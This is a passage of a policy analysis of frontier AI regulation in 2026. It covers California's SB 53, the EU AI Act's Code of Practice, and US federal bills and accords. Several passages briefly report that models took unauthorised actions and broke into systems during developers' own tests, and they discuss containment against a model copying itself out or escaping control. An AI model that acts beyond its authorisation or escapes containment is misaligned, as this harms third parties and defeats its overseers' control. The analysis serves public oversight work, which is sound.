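The Carnegie report of November 2026, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the theory behind these laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise, and public bodies check their claims. This keeps the system flexible because the state doesn't have to write technical rules.

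John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and values it for holding developers to their safety commitments. Neither report presents transparency as sufficient.

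So far, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The state receives incident reports and confidential summaries, and it can hear from whistleblowers and sue over false statements. But SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a model or repeat a company's test. Singer and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

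They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. More detail makes a framework easier to check, but it can also make the framework go out of date quickly, help attackers, and expose the company to more claims that it broke its commitments. SB 53 doesn't settle this trade-off, and it gives no agency the power to write rules on what a framework must contain. Officials can publish guidance, and the attorney general can decide which frameworks to challenge, but the developer always writes the first draft.

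Some of the people who developed this approach now work for organisations it affects. Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report and co-wrote the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

### Precise promises and vague ones

The main weakness of these laws is that they enforce only what the developer chose to promise. The table shows how two imaginary companies might describe the same safeguard against biological misuse. Each company then tests a new model, which scores 64% on laboratory troubleshooting, and releases it with a filter that blocks 91% of a fixed set of dangerous requests.

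| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Clause in the framework | If a model scores above 60% on our laboratory test, we will not release it until our filter blocks at least 95% of our set of dangerous requests | We assess biological risk before release and apply appropriate mitigations |
| What the attorney general would have to prove | The score, the blocking rate and the release date | That a filter blocking 91% was not "appropriate" |
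| Likely result | Company A broke its framework | Company B probably did not |

The two companies behaved identically and their models pose the same risk to the public, but only Company A is likely to pay a penalty. Three records from Company A's own files would prove the case against it. Company B can call an expert to testify that 91% is good by industry standards, and the attorney general would need another expert to say that it is not.

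Any lawyer who reviews a draft framework will notice that the numbers in Company A's clause add legal risk and bring no legal benefit, so the safest advice is to remove them. The law thus discourages precision and exposes the company most willing to commit itself to the most legal risk. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a finding that it broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and attract private lawsuits.

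Audits don't remove the incentive. An auditor who checks whether Company B applied "appropriate mitigations" will probably report that it did.

The two earlier proposals would have treated the companies more equally. Under New York's original ban, a court could have asked whether releasing either model created an unreasonable risk. "Unreasonable" is as vague as "appropriate", but a judge, rather than the company, would have applied it. SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm also did not depend on how a company worded its framework.

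Some general language in a safety framework is sensible. A test can become useless within months if newer models all score close to 100% or if its questions leak into training data. A developer that had committed to the test would then have to keep using it or publish a change and justify it. A framework may also have to cover an ability that nobody thought of testing until months after it was written. However, outsiders can't easily tell whether vague wording is prudent or evasive.

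Developers also have options between these two extremes. A company could promise that a safety committee will review the test results before every release. The attorney general could prove a breach by showing that the committee never met, but could do nothing if it met and approved a dangerous model. A company could also keep the numbers but add an exception, such as "unless senior management judges that the benefits outweigh the risks". Such a clause looks precise but promises little more than Company B's does. If lawyers shape the frameworks, both kinds of promise should become more common, because they look serious and are easy to keep.

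SB 53 puts some limits on vagueness. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a compliant framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds and applies safeguards. The attorney general could argue that Company B's single sentence describes neither. SB 53 also bans misleading statements. If Company B announced that its filter made the risk negligible when its own staff had concluded the opposite, the framework's vagueness would be no defence.

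### What publication can still achieve

Defenders of these laws can reply that a published framework is also useful outside court. Customers, journalists and the company's own staff can quote it back to the company and see what is missing. If Company A's framework includes a number and Company B's does not, readers learn something about Company B, even though no court will act on it. How much this matters depends on whether anyone with influence over the company reads the framework. A hospital choosing between two models might ask about the missing number, but most people who use a chatbot will never open the document.

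Frameworks should become easier to compare because every large developer has to cover the same ten matters. Readers can see which companies name their tests, use outside evaluators or explain how they protect their weights. Machine-readable summaries in Illinois would also help. But each company still picks its own tests, and a score of 60% on one may mean something quite different from 60% on another. According to Brookings, the hope behind SB 53 is that disclosure can create the information that future policy will need. Vague frameworks would supply less of it, though legislators could still see from a set of them where developers are unwilling to commit themselves.

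Annual review is a limited safeguard because a company must review its framework every year but doesn't have to change it or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged. A review would help most after an incident, when a decision to change nothing would be hard to defend.

The best argument for these laws is that they make it harder for a company to drop its commitments quietly. When frameworks were voluntary, a company under competitive pressure could delete a commitment from a web page and hope that nobody compared versions. A large developer now has to publish a material change and justify it within 30 days. Until it changes the text, it has to keep the commitment, and it can't claim to follow one that it has secretly dropped. These rules cover whatever a company had promised by the time they took effect, and several companies had already promised a good deal. But SB 53 doesn't stop a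 company from weakening its framework openly if it explains why, and ARI says that developers have backslid on safety over the past year.

A company that must publicly justify withdrawing any commitment has another reason not to make a precise one in the first place. The laws are therefore better at preserving existing commitments than at producing new ones.

ARI wants the government to decide what the frameworks must contain, arguing that companies that might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". Under the plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would still write frameworks, but the frameworks would have to meet federal standards, and government examiners and accredited private verifiers would check them. Company B could not then get by with promising little. The plan depends on officials who can write good technical standards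 and revise them as models change. Bailey doubts that prescriptive rules can do this.

A smaller reform would let the developer choose the numbers but require it to state them. For each threshold, the framework would have to name the test, the result that reaches the threshold and the safeguard that follows. The EU's Code of Practice already requires measurable capability levels for its four specified risks. Company B could still set its threshold far too high, but readers would see how high it was, and the attorney general could prove a breach from the company's own records.

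## The European Union's duties and its Code of Practice

A developer covered only by the US state laws can limit its legal exposure by promising little in its framework. That works less well in the EU, where the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk whatever they have promised. The Act does not specify how, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice.

### Two layers of duties

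The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
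- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

These duties affect safeguards only indirectly, through the information they produce. A company that builds a medical chatbot, for instance, can add its own checks if it knows where the underlying model is unreliable. Under the Code, as Kyrychenko and colleagues summarise it, providers must send such companies the information within 14 days of a request and keep old versions of it for ten years. The Code's copyright rules require providers' web crawlers to avoid known piracy sites and respect robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages that automated programs may not copy.

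artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The duties to reduce risks and secure the model directly require safeguards, and evaluations and incident reports are the evidence used to choose them. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

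### Why the method is in a code

Article 55 states its goals in a few lines. Legislators would have struggled to write more, because tests for dangerous abilities change much faster than EU law. For ordinary products, the EU fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists for general-purpose models, providers may rely on an approved code. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces the provision that requires the AI Office to encourage these codes, taking international approaches into account.

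Companies that follow the Code still face legal uncertainty, because one that completes every step could be found to have broken the Act. The Code warns that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under Article 53, only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume a company complies unless someone shows otherwise. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards write that signatories who follow the Code benefit from this presumption, but Article 53 does not grant it to them.

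Lawyers also disagree about what the Act means. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks many of its most consequential provisions on frontier AI have more than one reasonable interpretation. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category. This lets the Commission respond to new dangers without new legislation, but providers cannot be sure in advance how much they have to do.

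### From framework to model report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting Article 55, which a provider completes before release and repeats as the model changes.

The provider first writes a safety framework that sets risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and the safeguards each tier requires. The provider must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The provider must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. California's ten matters include neither the forecast nor this disclosure.

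The framework must also make specific people responsible for the risks. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these provisions and offers a checklist.

Next, the provider identifies the four risks listed in the Code and any others the model poses. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to find flaws in hospital software. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the criminals in the scenario could, which may mean retraining it or giving it extra tools. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most of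 these evaluations.

The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It may express the result as a percentage range or a word such as "moderate". It compares the evidence with its tiers, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not.

Safeguards against misuse must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the provider plans to release the model. For security, the provider writes a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and an outside group with the skills and €1 million budget described earlier. Besides encryption, the listed measures include a review, at least every six months, of who can access the weights, and isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

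Finally, the provider gives the AI Office a model report, which explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report contains all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so the AI Office can check whether the scores reflect what the model did. It also covers the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

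| Deadline | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release | Approves its framework |
| Five working days after approving it | Gives the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| By the day of release | Gives the AI Office the model report |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Updates the report, unless an exception applies |
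| At least every 12 months after release | Checks whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it |

If the AI Office believes a provider is acting in good faith, it may accept a short interim report on the day of release and the full report up to 15 working days later. The public sees much less than the AI Office, because providers publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Providers may also remove commercially sensitive information from these summaries.

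### When a risk is acceptable

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not define how much risk may remain. Under the Code, a provider may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable".

To apply this test, the provider must explain how its tiers or other criteria keep each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable. A model's hacking and manipulation risks could therefore each be acceptable separately, and the model could still fail because the combination is too dangerous. The provider must also include a safety margin, since tests can underestimate what a model can do and users can find ways around safeguards.

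The provider makes the first judgement, but the AI Office can examine its reasoning and conclude that the provider has not met its duties under the Act. Unlike New York's original ban on unreasonable risk, the Code also requires the provider to write down its reasoning before release, so it cannot invent a justification after an accident.

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. One provider might accept a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack and another only 0.1%, and both might call the risk low. The AI Office would have to argue that a provider's justification was inadequate without being able to show that the provider had exceeded a set limit.

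### A model that reaches a tier before release

Suppose a provider's framework has three tiers for hacking ability. A model reaches tier 2 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in at least 15 of 50 test systems without expert help. Earlier tests underestimated the provider's models, so it has set a safety margin and treats 12 as enough. Once a model reaches tier 2, the provider must let only vetted users generate attack code, filter everyone else's requests and tighten security around the weights. A model reaches tier 3 if it can break into a well-defended company network unaided, which none of the provider's models can do.

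Six weeks before the planned release, the new model succeeds on 13 systems. It reaches tier 2 only because of the margin. Reaching tier 2 limits what the provider can do next but does not ban the model.

| The provider may | The provider may not |
|---|---|
| Delay the model or release a restricted version with acceptable risk | Release the full version now and add the safeguards later |
| Reuse earlier test results that are still valid | Skip a new risk assessment after adding safeguards |
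| Raise the tier, if it can justify the change | Raise it without recording why and sending the AI Office the new version |
| Release the model without the AI Office's approval | Release it without giving the AI Office at least an interim report |

The provider builds a filter, and testers try to get attack code from the model through an ordinary account. They succeed in 9 of 60 attempts, and in 2 of 60 after the provider improves the filter. The Code has no pass mark for filters, so the provider has to explain why 2 successes in 60 is low enough, given the damage that one successful attacker could do. If the second round of tests also takes 20 working days, only two weeks remain for building the safeguards, and the release will probably be late.

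The provider could not use the same argument to justify publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filter or the vetting. The provider would have to show that the risk was acceptable without either safeguard.

Suppose that three months after a model's release, a researcher publishes a prompt that defeats its filter every time. The provider had listed this possibility in its model report as a condition that would undermine its justification for accepting the risk. It now has to reassess the risk and update the report. If it can no longer show that the risk is acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model until it can.

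### The dispute over outside evaluators

According to Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office consulted more than 1,400 stakeholders, and their disagreements over substance delayed the Code by two months. One dispute was over who should test the models. The third draft, from March 2025, would have committed providers to obtaining independent external assessments before release, with some exceptions. The European branch of the trade association CCIA objected that these assessments were burdensome.

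Industry argued that a code meant to explain the Act could not make independent external testing a duty, because the Act makes the provider responsible for evaluating its model and mentions both internal and external testing in a recital. It also objected on practical grounds that outside testers need access to unreleased models, which creates a security risk, and that few organisations have the necessary skills.

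Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, had already argued in a 2024 *Science* article with Geoffrey Hinton and others that regulators should make frontier developers give external auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. They warned that existing tests could easily miss problems.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides, since models took unauthorised actions in the developers' own tests and in one run by an outside body. Outside testers can find problems a company misses, but they need to contain the model at least as carefully as the company should.

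The final Code requires independent outside evaluation in addition to the provider's own, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most slightly higher than the earlier model's, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The earlier model can be one released before the Code, even if it never went through the Code's procedure. This exception helps a provider that releases a smaller or cheaper model, but a model significantly more capable at something dangerous would not qualify.

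The second exception applies if the provider searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how large the allowance must be. This exception could become common if demand for evaluators grows faster than supply.

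Outsiders who take part cannot block a release. The provider only has to include any available reports from them and explain whether and how their findings affected its decision. After release, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the provider must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider generally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

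Evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or otherwise. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on independence and qualifications. The experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

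### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller developers, and the safety chapter applies to them only if one of their models comes to pose systemic risk.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, and said in 2025 that the copyright provisions went too far. It was able to do so because the chapters are separate. During the drafting, *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* had proposed separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation. Separation makes it easier for a company to accept duties on safety while disputing those on copyright, but it also lets companies avoid the parts they dislike.

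Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either, though the Commission notes that some signatures take time to appear.

A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" with the Act, which the Commission then assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing the company's measures with those in the Code and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, concludes from the requests of August 2026 that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to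 comply with its three chapters in another way.

If that is right, the Code is less voluntary than it looks. A company that refuses to sign can use a different method, such as one without risk tiers, but it will have to convince officials who are used to judging companies by the Code. By refusing, the company mainly avoids committing to provisions that it thinks the Act does not require, such as the limit on delaying evaluators' publications.

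### Measurable tiers with no set level

The Code requires measurable tiers for the four risks it names but does not specify which tests to use or where to set the levels. The provider in the example set its level at 15 systems out of 50. Another provider could set the level at 40 on an easier test and release the same model without tier 2 safeguards. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh find that rules on risk assessment describe structure in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry them out.

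The Code's recitals help explain why it sets no fixed test score. In them, signatories recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and that a provider may find a better method than the usual one. A fixed score could soon have become obsolete, and one set too high would have given official approval to dangerous models.

The Code does limit providers' freedom in one way, by requiring their frameworks to be at least "state of the art". It defines this as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. A provider whose tiers are much weaker than its competitors' may therefore fall short. The AI Office is well placed to notice this because it receives every signatory's framework unredacted. But if all providers set their tiers too high, comparing them will not reveal the problem.

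Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that companies partly set themselves and that are hard to compare. In her view, deciding what "safe" means or when to stop testing is a choice as well as a technical matter, and companies do not have to disclose it as one. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The choices are harder for the public to see than for the AI Office, because signatories must keep a record of their key decisions and give it to the Office on request.

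Because the methods are immature, there is good reason not to fix the levels yet, but less reason to let every provider use tests that nobody can compare. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories and could ask them to run a shared set of tests alongside their own, with no pass mark. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a prototype that groups 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four named risks. Choosing the benchmarks that gave the clearest evidence for each risk required judgement, because most benchmarks measure one narrow behaviour and the legal categories are broad. Model developers can also train their models on the questions in public tests, a problem that private tests avoid.

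## Government testing, approval and power to block a model in the United States

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider can release a model without the AI Office's approval. US federal law does not require approval or a safety framework. But in 2026 the federal government began asking to see models before release, restricted who could use two of them, and agreed on controls with the companies that build them. By December, members of Congress had proposed several ways to give the government legal power to stop a model.

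### Mythos and the June measures

The Commerce Department has tested models by agreement since 2024. In August of that year, its AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its staff could look for dangerous abilities and suggest improvements, but the companies still decided whether to release a model.

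For a while, the federal government showed little interest in going further. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but the government later turned against regulation because it feared it would discourage AI development.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of Mythos reopened the question of whether the government should have power over model releases. No law required the restriction, so a competitor could have sold an equally capable model to the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support a frontier AI bill, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Her Republican partner on the bill, Jay Obernolte of California, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him.

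Executive order 14409 followed on 2 June. Mollenkamp, of CQ-Roll Call, describes its system as voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Early access lasts at most 30 days, or about 21 working days. The EU Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind, so reviewers could finish one full round of tests, but the developer would have little time left to fix anything they found.

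The export control directive of 12 June was compulsory. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when it happens inside the United States, so the government could restrict access to Mythos and Fable without a statute on AI safety. A company can obey such a directive by checking its customers' citizenship, without improving a filter or running another test, so such directives add little to the safeguards in a safety framework.

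### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, after the summer's break-ins. As Mascellino summarises it, the accord has four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways
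- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports

Banks similarly divide the work among staff who run the controls, staff who check them, and auditors. The accord therefore mainly concerns how a company organises itself, which makes it similar to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. It also applies from training onwards, so it covers the internal tests in which the break-ins began. But none of the four commitments sets a level of danger at which a company must keep a model off the market.

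Trump said AI companies should police themselves, but he was also considering a 10-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the voluntary safety pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

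The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, agreed some with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls.
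- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has minimum standards to check against. As Stan notes, the companies have no deadline for finishing the audits, and a company that missed every date that was set would not break any law. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives one definite purpose for the controls, to ensure that models do not enter technical systems "in unexpected ways".

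### Approval without a licensing law

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Because the current review and accord are voluntary, this claim makes sense mainly as a description of how companies behave in practice. Since June, developers have known that the government can restrict a model by other means. A developer therefore has good reason to submit its model and wait until officials have no more objections, even though no statute requires it to.

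Informal approval can prevent a dangerous release and is available now, while every bill is still waiting for a vote. But it gives the developer no right to a decision by a certain date, to written reasons or to an appeal. Outsiders cannot easily tell what officials tested or why they were satisfied. Informal approval is weakest against a reckless developer, which could decline the review and release the model anyway.

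### How the proposals would work

Proposals for federal approval predate Mythos. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the programme would have examined a system's training data and weights and included red-teaming. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive reading from a research institute that warns about superintelligence, adds that the department would have had 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, with licensing as one option.

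The table compares five later proposals. The first three were before Congress or in circulation as public drafts in December 2026.

| Proposal | Who tests | Whose standard | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | It could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for federal approval | It could refuse approval, which a developer needs before release |
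| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government's | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute in September | A duty of care | It could block a release, and the company could go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | None set by the government | The Commerce Department could ask a federal court for an order |

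#### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte first published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft left out the states' condition that a catastrophe must come from a single incident. Many smaller harms might therefore have counted together as one catastrophe. The shorter FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

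The July text set a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in later substantial modifications, and sorted developers partly by their AI spending, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A "large" developer had $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, according to the online analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. The text required large developers to publish a safety framework, register and undergo an annual audit. This definition would have covered some well-funded start-ups that the states' revenue test misses.

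Under the July text, as the Foundation for American Innovation describes it, an ordinary large developer needed a certificate that it complied with its chosen framework. For a very large developer, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether its safety practices were adequate. This second check goes further than the state laws, because a verifier could reject a filter as too weak even if the developer's framework promised nothing better.

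The July text also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this power covered development, it could have applied to a model the company had never released.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues say it relies on independent verifiers and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, as the other two bills do. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

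Without a federal standard, verifiers must decide for themselves what is safe enough. A developer that can choose its verifier will tend to prefer a lenient one. The July text required verifiers to hold a licence, but this helps only if officials are willing to revoke it.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, MONITOR, also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require a developer to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Under FRONTIER, the developer could go ahead unless officials stepped in. If the regulator were short of staff, models would therefore be delayed under MONITOR but released unexamined under FRONTIER.

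A licence mainly adds a waiting period before a developer can release a finished model. The developer would need to complete its tests, fix the problems they revealed and protect the weights while it waited. A framework that the developer writes itself can allow release on the day the tests end. However, the approval requirement applies to release, so it would do little about a model used only inside the company.

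#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published an outline of this bill on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include mandatory frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

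Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. A developer could no longer avoid a safeguard by setting its own threshold too high. If the standard required a filter to withstand a certain kind of attack, every covered developer would need a filter that could.

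The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, might have been able to claim its losses from OpenAI regardless of what OpenAI had promised in its framework. This liability would give developers a financial reason to isolate their test environments, limit agents' access to the internet and monitor what the agents do. The rule would probably do less about deliberate misuse, because it covers unintended actions and a criminal who directs an attack intends it.

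SAFE is also the first of the three bills to directly address the speed of AI progress. CAISI could make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, which would presumably include computing power. Under this wording the company states the limit, so the strength of the requirement depends heavily on whether CAISI could reject a loose one. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. None of the ten matters that California requires a company's framework to cover involves a limit on how fast the company may advance.

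OpenAI expects AI-assisted research to create challenges that existing institutions are not equipped to handle, according to its policy blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology annotates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to their statement by directing CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their own successors. Tracking would not by itself slow development, but CAISI could hardly enforce a limit without some such measurement.

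Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main requirements would begin in July 2028. Until then, the government would rely largely on the emergency power, which would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues see this delay as the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, though, because CAISI would first have to write standards and find people able to apply them.

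Another bipartisan House bill would revive the "kill switch" for advanced AI, a safeguard that disappeared from California's law after the veto of SB 1047. Supporters quoted in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* compare such controls to the brakes on a car.

#### The Senate negotiators' duty of care

In September, senators were working on a bill that would give developers a general duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters based its report on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

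Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. They disagreed mainly over who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, but it was not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December.

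A duty of care requires a company to do what a careful developer would do, so the company could not escape it by promising little. A developer that knew its filter was easy to defeat might have to improve it even if its framework never mentioned filters. But the duty does not specify how good the filter must be. Courts would probably decide that case by case, often after an accident, unless officials used the blocking power first.

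### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

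These figures match California's, but SB 53 uses them to help define the risks that a developer has to describe and manage, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government may act. The word "imminent" would limit that power further. A test can show that a model would help somebody make a pathogen, but rarely that anybody is about to try, so officials might have strong evidence of a dangerous ability and still fail to meet the threshold.

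Even if they met it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

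Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. They would report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for the evaluators or the models, so stronger federal rules would need another act of Congress. The draft would also override some state laws.

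Hashim nevertheless thinks the draft improves on the July FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. The draft would also strengthen safeguards most in these areas. For example, a company would have to prepare for a model escaping a test environment, even if its framework did not cover this.

Anthropic first defended the text as a set of "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. The critics have a strong case against requiring both an imminent danger and a court order in advance, because officials could be left without the power to delay a risky release. Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is easier to defend,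 since the government had restricted access to the company's models in June without going to court.

### The case for a licence and the case against

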